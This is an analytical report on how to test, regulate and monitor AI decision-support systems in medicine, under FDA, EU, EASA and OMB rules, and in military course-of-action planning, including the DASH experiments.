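Results for small groups can be falsely reassuring. In their second silent trial, Kwong and colleagues reported a hit rate of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. They took hit rates above 90% in every subgroup as support for the model's safety. But the girls had only six obstructed kidneys in total, and six hits without a miss are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 61%. To claim 95% for girls, the researchers would have needed 59 obstructed kidneys from girls. A buyer who cares about a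 particular group needs to plan the sample size for that group from the start.

### Advice from language models

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester who asks each question only once may miss how consistent the answers are. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions five times, and both are right 80% of the time. Model A always gets the same 80 questions right and the same 20 wrong. Model B has an 80% chance of being right each time it answers a question, so it gets only about 33 of the 100 right all five times. A user who asks model B a question again may notice that the answers conflict and look into it. Asking model A again would reassure her even when it is wrong, because its errors are consistent.

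The repeated answers also provide different amounts of evidence for the two models. Model A's 500 answers are no more informative than 100, because each repeat was certain to match the first. Its true accuracy could be from 71% to 87%. If model B is equally reliable on every question, its 500 answers count as 500 cases and the range is 76% to 83%. Most models will fall between these two. Testers should ask each question several times, but repeating questions can't make up for having too few of them.

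Users will phrase the same question in different ways, so the test should include their wording. The tester has to record the model's version, instructions and settings, because a change to any of them can change the answers.

Open-ended answers need graded scoring. For a summary of a patient's records, graders might have a list of ten facts that it should contain and a list of errors that would endanger the patient. They should count the dangerous errors separately, because a summary that includes nine of the ten facts but omits a penicillin allergy would otherwise score 90%. The 3/n rule then applies to the dangerous errors, so if 100 summaries have none, the true rate could still be 3%.

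At least two people should grade a sample of the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. Their raw agreement can be misleading because some of it is due to chance. If each grader passes 80% of answers, they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, they have achieved only (80 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 38%, of the possible improvement on chance. This figure is called Cohen's kappa. When it is low, the scoring rules are probably too vague to support an accuracy requirement. A developer who uses another language model as the grader needs to check it against human graders in the same way.

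A high score for the model alone is weak evidence that its users will make good decisions. In his 2026 review, Sánchez found only one randomised trial of doctors using AI for open-ended diagnosis. Working from written cases, doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. There may be other trials, because Sánchez selected studies by himself and did not aim to be exhaustive. Newer models are more capable than GPT-4, but a better model would not necessarily help these doctors, who gained almost nothing from access to one that scored 18 points higher than doctors working without it.

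By contrast, the students in Cohen and colleagues' experiment did better than the model on logic questions, where they could check its arguments line by line. The doctors may have rejected correct answers or asked questions that never led the model to the diagnosis. Evaluators can tell these two explanations apart only if they keep the full conversations and let participants write their own questions.

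### After approval

A test result describes one version of a system, at one place and time. Hospitals replace scanners, change how they record data and take in different patients, and vendors update their software. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 of a mammography system gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, which was used in the MASAI trial. The results for interval cancers were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%).

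The newer version looks better, but a hospital whose only evidence is MASAI has no trial showing how radiologists work with that version. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run updated software on them. This would quickly check for a loss of accuracy, but it would repeat only the first stage of testing because the radiologists would not make new decisions.

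Users can't be relied on to notice quickly when a system becomes less accurate. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches using an automated aid. The aid's accuracy started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked the aid's individual outputs and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

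The table shows the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button, for the aid that began at 90%. The percentages are calculated from the coefficients that Tan and colleagues report.

| Cases seen | No decline | Fell to 85% | Fell to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 40 | 2% | 13% | 53% |
| 60 | 4% | 28% | 79% |
| 80 | 6% | 43% | 89% |
| 100 | 9% | 55% | 94% |

After 40 cases, when the aid was making twice as many errors as before, only about half of the participants would have reported it. After 100 cases, many would still have missed the smaller decline. Tan and colleagues also found that by then participants whose aid had begun at 75% would report a smaller loss than those who had started with a more accurate aid (2.5 points, compared with 4.6). They suggest that people who start with a very accurate aid tend to dismiss its early errors as bad luck. However, participants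 with the 75% aid were also more likely to report a fault that did not exist. By the same calculation, 31% of them would have done so after 100 cases without any decline.

The participants knew to watch for a decline, so staff who are busy with patients will probably take longer to notice one. But much of the delay comes from the small number of errors, so better attention would not remove it. Even with a record of every error, a hospital would have to check about 69 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a fall to 85%, it would need about 250.

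The hospital should therefore do the monitoring itself and decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the system. For example, it might check 100 randomly chosen cases a month and suspend the system if it got 18 or more wrong. If accuracy is still 90%, the chance of a needless suspension is about 1% in any month and 11% over a year. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, the chance of suspension is 73% in the first month and 93% within two months.

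Under MASAI's stopping rule, the researchers could have halted the trial if the AI group's detection rate was three cancers per 1,000 women or lower. Standard reading found about five. After 80,000 women had been screened, the AI group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000. The researchers also monitored the share of women called back throughout the trial, because a fall below the usual 2.1% could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

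A figure like the call-back rate is useful because it is available immediately, whereas correct answers may take years. Hospitals can also track the number of alerts, the amount of missing data and the spread of scores. When Kwong and colleagues' model flagged every kidney, anyone counting flags could have seen the fault on the first day, long before surgeons knew which children needed an operation. A sudden change in these figures doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, but it can justify a pause while someone checks.

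Withdrawal rules should also cover how staff use the system. If staff begin to accept nearly all advice, or spend half as long on it as they did in the simulation, team accuracy may have fallen even though the software is unchanged. The rules must also name someone with the authority to switch the system off, since a vendor or a manager who has paid for it may prefer to wait. Hospitals have little experience to draw on. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that many publications call for rules on retiring models, but few show how organisations monitor and retire them in practice.

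Finally, staff need to be able to work without the system. This was easy in MASAI, where 306 women whose images the software failed to score received standard care. It may be harder after years of use. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become bowel cancer) during colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The study compared two periods, so something else may have caused the drop. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that switches off a failing system could make worse decisions than it did before buying the system. Regular work without the system would help staff keep their skills and would let the hospital measure how well they perform unaided.

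## What civil regulators require

The FDA, the European Union's AI Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) all have requirements or guidance relevant to accuracy, users and time. None of them sets a numerical minimum accuracy for decision support systems in general.

| | Accuracy | Users | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical decision support | Makers should disclose validation results | Exemption only for software used by health professionals | Urgent use rules out the exemption |
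| EU AI Act, high-risk AI | "Appropriate" level, declared in the instructions | People who can interpret and override the output | No minimum |
| EASA, machine learning in aviation | "Appropriate" level, with more evidence where the risk is higher | Explanations suited to the user's expertise | Explanations suited to the urgency |
| OMB, high-impact AI in federal agencies | Tests before use and comparison with the existing process | Trained operators | No minimum |

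### The FDA's four criteria

American law treats much medical software as a medical device, so its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. Congress narrowed the legal definition of a device in December 2016, and the FDA's guidance explains which decision support now falls outside it. The maker must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors.
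2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

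The FDA classifies decision support software that meets all four criteria as "non-device". It regulates the rest as devices (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

The first criterion excludes all software that reads X-rays or mammograms, however much time the radiologist has. It also distinguishes single measurements from continuous ones. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern.

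The third criterion limits who the users can be. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, even if its maker wouldn't need clearance to offer the same program to doctors. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that under the FDA's 2022 guidance, this criterion also required software to give a list of options, which was awkward when only one made medical sense. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't explained how developers should judge whether only one option is appropriate.

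To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers disclose the following in the software or its labelling:

- **Users and patients:** what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** what data the software needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good they have to be.
- **Method and development data:** how the software arrives at its recommendations, and what data it rests on, in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether those data represent her own patients.
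- **Validation:** the results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely.
- **The individual case:** the relevant facts about this patient, and any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Developers may use another approach if it also lets the professional review the basis for the advice. The FDA wants them to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader. It also says some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice.

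Good performance doesn't compensate for poor disclosure. In one of the FDA's examples, software uses a radiologist's written findings to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its users have enough time and training to assess the evidence. The software is still a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose which inputs it uses, how the cases were spread across sites and types of patient, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A less accurate program could be exempt if its developer disclosed all this.

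That approach makes sense if disclosure helps users catch errors, but the experiments give only limited support for this. The optometrists in Gomez and colleagues' study accepted wrong advice more often when they could see the main factors behind it. The fourth criterion depends on whether users can review the advice, but people who can review it may not do so, or may do it badly.

### When a decision is time-critical

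The FDA issued its revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Both versions treat software for urgent decisions as a device, as the 2022 guidance did, but for a different reason. In 2022, the FDA held that such software failed the third criterion. Critics objected that the law's wording on recommendations doesn't mention urgency. The FDA now holds that urgent use counts against software under the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. According to the National Law Review, the 6 January text still linked urgency to the third criterion in at least one place, possibly by oversight. The FDA describes the 29 January version as a minor correction that deletes a reference to time-critical decisions.

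The FDA's new reasoning is easier to defend because the agency now explains why time matters. It argues that people over-rely on automation more in urgent situations because they can't adequately consider other information. Swaroop and colleagues' experiment supports this, since people who saw the advice first accepted more bad advice when they had a timer.

The guidance still doesn't define "time-critical", a gap Covington noted in the 2022 version. The National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings. The FDA's examples give some idea of what it covers.

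| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a type of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends a type of care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

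These examples leave a wide gap between 24 hours and 90 days. Elsewhere, the FDA classes software as support for time-critical decisions if it uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care. A doctor who receives such a warning might have days to respond, so "time-critical" can't simply mean "within minutes".

A more useful definition would compare the time available with the time needed to check the advice, as in the car buyer's time budget. By that definition, a decision with a ten-minute deadline is time-critical if the doctor needs half an hour to read the studies behind the advice, but not if she only needs a minute to check one laboratory value. The same decision could be time-critical for a trainee but not for a consultant. A developer would have to time real users, which is more work than consulting a list of examples but would give a clearer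 answer.

Software that counts as a device can still be useful in an emergency. One of the FDA's examples of a device is a sepsis alert, such as the one Epic's model gives. Stricter oversight suits such software because its accuracy matters most when users have little time to catch its errors. However, the guidance sets no accuracy requirement for sepsis alerts.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main design requirements on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants and prioritising emergency patients. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, and AI in these products can also count as high-risk. Articles 13 to 15 cover information for users, human oversight and accuracy.

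Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy found in testing, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system works for particular groups of people and help the deployer interpret the system's output.

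Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), especially when the system gives recommendations to human decision-makers.

Awareness and authority may not be enough for overseers to catch errors. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment were trained to judge an X-ray and free to reject the advice, but wrong advice still often misled them. Article 14 sets no limit on how often overseers may miss errors and no minimum time for review, but it requires oversight measures to suit the risks and the context of use. A provider who knows that users will have ten seconds should therefore design oversight measures that work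 in that time.

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera images, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The second check helps only when it catches errors the first one missed. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, 4% of false matches will get past both. If the same faces tend to fool both people, the share will be closer to 20%.

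The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the level and the relevant accuracy measures in the instructions. The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make the declared figures comparable.

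Until then, much depends on which measures a provider considers relevant. A provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 90% for a system whose alerts are mostly false, as in the earlier example with a base rate of 2%. Hospitals need the hit rate and the false alarm rate to calculate the predictive value at their own base rate.

Providers don't have to comply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. The EU has since postponed them, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Hospitals and employers that buy a system before then can still ask for the same information in the contract.

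Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that providers sell, or organisations use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same planning software to an army and to a civil rescue service, the Act can therefore still apply to the civil use.

### European aviation guidance

EASA goes further than the other three bodies in connecting explanations to users and time. Its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) sets objectives for companies that want approval for AI in aviation. The paper isn't binding, and EASA describes it as a basis for later rules.

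EASA's expectations depend on how much the system changes the user's work. A Level 1A system adds to the information people already use, and needs no explanations beyond those that existing rules on cockpit and display design require. One example is an AI-enhanced conflict probe that helps check an aircraft's climb. A Level 1B system helps people choose, for instance by suggesting the best airport for a diversion, and they need explanations to judge the suggestion. A Level 2 system also takes some decisions or actions itself under human oversight.

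For each output that matters to the task, the company should work out whether users need an explanation. If they do, the explanation must be clear and valid, and must allow users to judge whether the decision is appropriate. It might cover the data sources, the weight of each factor, or a trade-off between cost and risk.

In its objective on level of detail (EXP-13), EASA tells companies to consider the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how far users trust the system. It expects novices to need more detail than experts. It wants short explanations in urgent situations, because users may be unable to absorb long ones. It also warns that an explanation can be too short to understand, so the designer has to find a balance.

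The objective on timing (EXP-15) tells companies to decide when each explanation should appear, and another (EXP-16) lets users ask for more detail. EASA distinguishes several moments:

- **Before the operation:** what users learn in training helps them interpret the system's behaviour later. EASA calls this latent explainability.
- **Before an action:** users need a warning if the action will affect the operation. For example, pilots should know before the system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft flies.
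- **During an action:** users may need to know about choices with long-term effects.
- **After an action:** in a time-critical situation, an explanation may have no benefit at the time and can come later.

This advice fits the experiments in which explanations lost their value under a deadline. But an explanation given after the event can't prevent the first error, and a better display can't make up for poor training or an inaccurate system.

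EASA's guidance on trust is less convincing. It suggests that users who trust the system may accept less detail, while those with little trust may want more to build it. People who trust a system too much are the most likely to accept its errors, so giving them less to check could lead them to accept even more. Letting users choose their own level of detail, which EASA also recommends where the system allows it, carries the same risk. Designers should therefore set the level of detail by how well users catch errors in tests.

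On accuracy, EASA (2026) asks whether a model performs its function "at an appropriate level of performance" and wants the amount of evidence to match the risk. In this paper, written for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA says that a software tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for safety without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. EASA adds that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

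Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In its summary, EASA describes the proposal as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds further AI techniques and more autonomous systems. Comments closed on 12 August.

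### US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how American federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. It requires agencies to follow minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it affects patients' diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*.

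Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If the vendor won't share the model or its data, the agency can send the system queries and examine the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The agency must also complete an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with its existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.

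Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators periodically and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision must have access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. OMB recognises that a person can't always approve an action in advance, for example when an automatic safety mechanism has to act immediately to prevent harm. The agency must still decide what kind of oversight is appropriate.

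Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they follow these practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply, unless an exception applies. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must review the waiver every year. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver where law and policy allow.

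The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and its minimum practices don't bind the intelligence agencies. Separate policies govern military uses.

OMB's definition of high-impact AI has the same weakness as the FDA's fourth criterion. Both depend on how much people rely on the output, but officials or manufacturers can judge that reliance before anyone has measured it. Suppose an agency says the output of its system for assessing benefit claims is one factor among many, but its staff accept 97% of the recommendations, including nearly all the wrong ones. The output is then, in practice, the principal basis for their decisions, which the agency could discover by running a simulation with the intended users before it classifies the system.

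### Whether the rules should set a number

One reason not to set a fixed number is that measured accuracy depends on how evaluators count correct non-alerts. Rein and colleagues counted them in two ways, and the same air traffic software scored above 96% by one method and below 20% by the other. Under a legal minimum of 90%, it would pass by the first method and fail by the second. Regulators could prescribe a method, but the right minimum would still vary with the base rate, the harm of each kind of error and the skill of the users.

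A flexible standard can also become stricter without a change in the law. If better systems become normal, the state of the art in Recital 74 rises with them. A figure written into a statute would stay the same, and developers who had reached it would have little legal reason to improve their systems further.

However, a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy is hard to enforce. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds among the questions that need a contextual assessment and have no yes-or-no answer. Two competent assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same product. The provider makes the first judgement and has an interest in a low standard, and a small hospital may not have the staff to challenge that judgement. The uncertainty can also hurt developers, who may spend years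 on a product without knowing what level of accuracy an authority will accept.

Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in the Michigan test, which shows the danger of having no minimum standard. But a 70% minimum for accuracy would not have excluded the model, because its accuracy was about 80%. A minimum for the share of sepsis cases detected would have caught the problem, though a useful rule would also have to limit false alarms.

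Regulators could instead require the buyer or provider to state, before the test, the lowest acceptable performance for a named task, group of users and deadline, and to justify it by the consequences of errors. An independent reviewer could then challenge the figure. The MASAI researchers did something similar when they published their margin in advance. OMB's impact assessment comes close, because it includes a comparison with the existing process, a reviewer and a signature. But it lets agencies support the expected benefit with qualitative analysis instead of measurements, so an agency can comply without stating how accurate the system has to be.

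A regulator could reasonably go further and set the figures itself for a few narrow tasks, such as reading screening mammograms, where the users are similar everywhere and follow-up eventually shows who had cancer. It could not do this for decisions that have no ground truth.

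## Military planning

A commander's choice between military plans has no ground truth, because nobody carries out the rejected plans. Planning software still has to meet some standard before a staff relies on it, and that standard should depend on how the staff works.

### How a staff plans

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, that has to take a hill and secure a road. The battalion plans in five steps.

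1. Understand the mission. The commander and staff read the order from the headquarters above them. Some tasks are explicit, such as taking the hill. The commander has to infer others, such as securing a route to reach it.
2. Develop courses of action. In the example, ridges run across the battalion's path and help the defenders, while the road runs lengthwise and lets the attackers move quickly. Staff officers might draft one plan that follows the road and another that crosses the ridges.
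3. War-game the plans. The staff play each one out against what they expect the enemy to do, usually with an intelligence officer as the enemy.
4. Compare them, for example by chance of success and expected losses.
5. Decide. The commander chooses a plan, and the staff turn it into orders for the units below.

Throughout, intelligence officers study the ground, the weather and the enemy, and update their estimate of what the enemy will do.

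The units that carry out the plan also need time to prepare. A common US Army rule of thumb is that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to the units below it. With 12 hours until an attack, the battalion's staff would have at most four hours. Under a tighter deadline, the commander and staff can take shortcuts, but each one removes a chance to find a mistake. The staff can work on several steps at once, and the commander can ask for two plans instead of four or have the staff war-game only the favourite.

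### Why plans are hard to score

Even when a commander carries out a plan, the result provides little evidence of the plan's quality, because luck and the enemy's strength also affect the outcome. Suppose one planning method leads to success 70% of the time and another 50%. An evaluator would need about 90 comparable operations with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no army could run that test in war.

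Unlike a tumour, an enemy can also learn how a staff plans and prepare for the option the staff tends to choose. The table gives invented chances of success for the battalion's two plans.

| | Enemy guards the ridges (60% likely) | Enemy guards the road (40% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack along the road | 70% | 10% | 46% |
| Attack over the ridges | 50% | 60% | 54% |

A staff that war-games only the most likely enemy action will choose the road, although the ridges are better on average. The road is better only if the chance that the enemy guards the ridges is above 71%. If the enemy discovers that the battalion favours the road, the battalion's chance of success there falls to 10%. A plan's score therefore depends on an estimate of how the enemy will behave, and the enemy can change its behaviour.

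Mistakes in a plan also tend to be discovered late. If a plan sends tanks over a bridge that can't carry them, a staff officer who checks the weight limit the evening before can correct the plan in a few minutes. If nobody notices until the first tank arrives, the whole column stops, and other units may already be attacking on the assumption that the tanks are coming. Mistakes in analysing the mission are even worse, because every course of action then serves the wrong purpose.

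Finally, the software starts from uncertain information. Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, describe German Army studies, from around 2000, of using simulations to support real operations. An exercise begins from a known situation, and its organisers can adjust the data or work around something the simulation lacks. In an operation, the staff must build the starting situation from vague, incomplete and contradictory reports, and rebuild it whenever new reports change their assumptions. A simulation that is adequate for training may therefore be unsuitable for choosing a plan.

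### Explanations for the commander, the staff and the units

The people who use a plan have different decisions to make and different amounts of time.

| User | Decision | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Which plan to choose and what risk to accept | How the plans differ, and which assumptions would change the choice |
| Staff officer | Whether the plan would work | The data, the calculations and the result of each stage of the war game |
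| Subordinate unit | How to do its part, and when to depart from the plan | Its task and timings, the purpose behind them and the signs that an assumption has failed |

Park and colleagues want the software to show how it reached each predicted outcome, at which stage a plan gains or loses its advantage, and what might need adjusting. This level of detail suits staff officers, who have the most time and can check it. A commander with five minutes may only need to know that the first plan is better unless the enemy's reserve moves before dawn.

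A platoon leader needs to know the reason for her task, not the calculated probability of success. If she is sent to take a hill and knows that the battalion wants it so that other units can use the road, she can adapt when she finds the hill empty. Scouts who might see the enemy's reserve move need to know that the plan depends on it staying where it is. If software gives units their tasks without such assumptions, the people best placed to see that the plan is failing won't recognise it.

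### How software generates and ranks plans

One way to produce plans is to simulate many and keep the best. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a system of this kind that Schubert, Hansen and colleagues built at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. It recommends where a battalion should place its platoons (small units of armoured infantry or tanks) to stop an enemy advancing across a peninsula north of Stockholm.

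The map has 14 places where fighting can occur. Ten platoons can be distributed among them in about 289 billion ways, far too many to simulate. The software starts with 256 arrangements chosen to cover the range of possibilities. It then creates new ones by moving a platoon or mixing two existing arrangements, using high-scoring arrangements more often. After simulating each new arrangement, it keeps the best 256. With ten platoons, it tests about 4,500 arrangements before it stops finding better ones.

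In each simulation, the platoons move along the roads and fight when they meet the enemy. The software takes losses from US Army tables and removes a unit whose strength falls to 30% of its original value. It ranks the arrangements by a score, which simplifies to

score = 1.1 × enemy strength left − 0.2 × own strength left

Lower scores are better. The weights make surviving enemy strength 5.5 times as important as the same amount of one's own strength. That ratio reflects a judgement about what the battle is for. A commander who needs the battalion again next week might want a lower ratio, which could change the ranking, so the software should let the commander set the ratio.

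A full search with ten platoons took an average of 456 seconds on 12 processor cores. When a decision can't wait, the software can show the best arrangement found so far. The quality of this early answer depends on the difficulty of the problem. With ten platoons, the search found a winning arrangement quickly. With seven, the smallest number that could stop the enemy, few arrangements won, and the early results varied much more. A commander who takes an early answer should therefore see whether it wins in the simulation and whether the search is still improving.

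Schubert and colleagues were also concerned that a commander given a single recommendation could only accept or reject it. Many of the best arrangements are nearly identical, so the software groups similar ones and shows the best in each group. With seven platoons, it formed 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning arrangement. The software can also replay a battle in stages, so a staff officer can follow and question it. In the best arrangement for seven platoons, for example, one platoon delays the enemy before five others fight the decisive battle further back.

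This work shows that a search can produce distinct options within minutes. It doesn't establish that the plans would work, because the simulated enemy follows fixed routes however the battle goes, and the simulation ignores terrain and weather. A search through thousands of arrangements is also likely to favour plans that benefit from the simulation's mistakes, such as one that relies on driving at full speed through a marsh. Schubert and colleagues didn't compare the results with plans made by officers, and they leave open how a commander should interact with the system.

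Park and colleagues propose software for the whole planning process. A language model would extract the tasks from the order, and other models would combine maps, weather, images and reports into a picture of the enemy. An AI war game would then test the courses of action and recommend one. The software is still a design, and its developers have not yet tested it in simulation.

One of the paper's better ideas is to draw observed enemy units with solid lines and those inferred by the software with dashed lines, so that a staff officer can see at a glance which parts of the picture are guesses. The software would base these guesses partly on enemy doctrine, for example by expecting command posts on high ground along the main line of attack. An enemy who knew this could put a decoy there and the real command post elsewhere.

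The proposal has two other weaknesses. Its war game tests each plan against the enemy's most likely action, which would select the wrong plan in the example of the road and the ridges. Park and colleagues also say that current AI can generate all possible courses of action if it has the necessary data. This is implausible, because placing just ten platoons in the Swedish example gives billions of possibilities. Any practical system has to leave most plans unexamined, and its users need to know how it chooses which ones to examine.

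### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared planning software with people in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each experiment, teams from software companies and the Air Force had about two weeks to build tools and try them with military operators in a simulated battle. The table gives the main results from 2025, most of them reported by the Air Force's own officers and press office.

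| | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (April) | Decide which actions are possible and allowed | Decisions about seven times faster | Three times as many valid answers, with errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2 (July) | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 3 (September) | Generate full courses of action | Up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best system, 48% for people |

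The first result may partly reflect practice, because the operators worked through a scenario without the software before facing similar ones with it (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Having half of the teams use the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

In the second experiment, some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle, so they are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

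The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true, since people make unworkable plans too. But the developers had already seen what went wrong when the 90% estimate was made, so it could be confirmed only by testing the software on new problems.

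The number of solutions made them difficult to check. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator who needed 30 seconds to check a solution and had three minutes for each problem could check six. The software ranked its solutions, so in practice the quality of the top few matters far more than the quality of the rest.

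Operators may also have found it hardest to check the suggestions that could help them most. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, an Air Force sergeant says that the exercise made him consider space and naval equipment he would not have thought of, but that he lacks the training to make full use of it. Someone in his position can't easily tell when the software is wrong to suggest such equipment.

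Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, in the third experiment, the software generated plans up to 90% faster than traditional methods and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. Some reports swap these two percentages. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. A 90% reduction from 19 minutes leaves about two minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said the systems took less than one minute. The two speed figures may therefore come from different comparisons.

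The comparison is between the best of seven teams' systems and people in general, and the best of seven will look better than it is. If seven systems each had a true viability of 80% and judges rated 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 89% by chance alone. Luck of this size can't explain a gap between 97% and 48%, but a fair comparison would also include the average system's score and the best human crew's.

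The conditions were also difficult for the human operators. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most had experience of air operations but had to plan for several kinds of forces at once. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of weapon data that the operators had to remember or look up under pressure. The company with the best system had reformatted all the data and reworked the text so that its software could use them.

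The result is still useful despite these conditions, since staffs in a real war will also face unfamiliar problems under stress. It suggests that software can be much better than hurried people at applying a large set of written facts. It is weaker evidence of how software compares with experienced planners working on familiar problems with their own data.

The missing detail about scoring is a larger gap. The Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who judged them, how many plans the judges rated, or whether they knew which plans came from software. The 97% figure describes the software's recommendations, not team accuracy. One participant told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, so a plan from the software may still need work.

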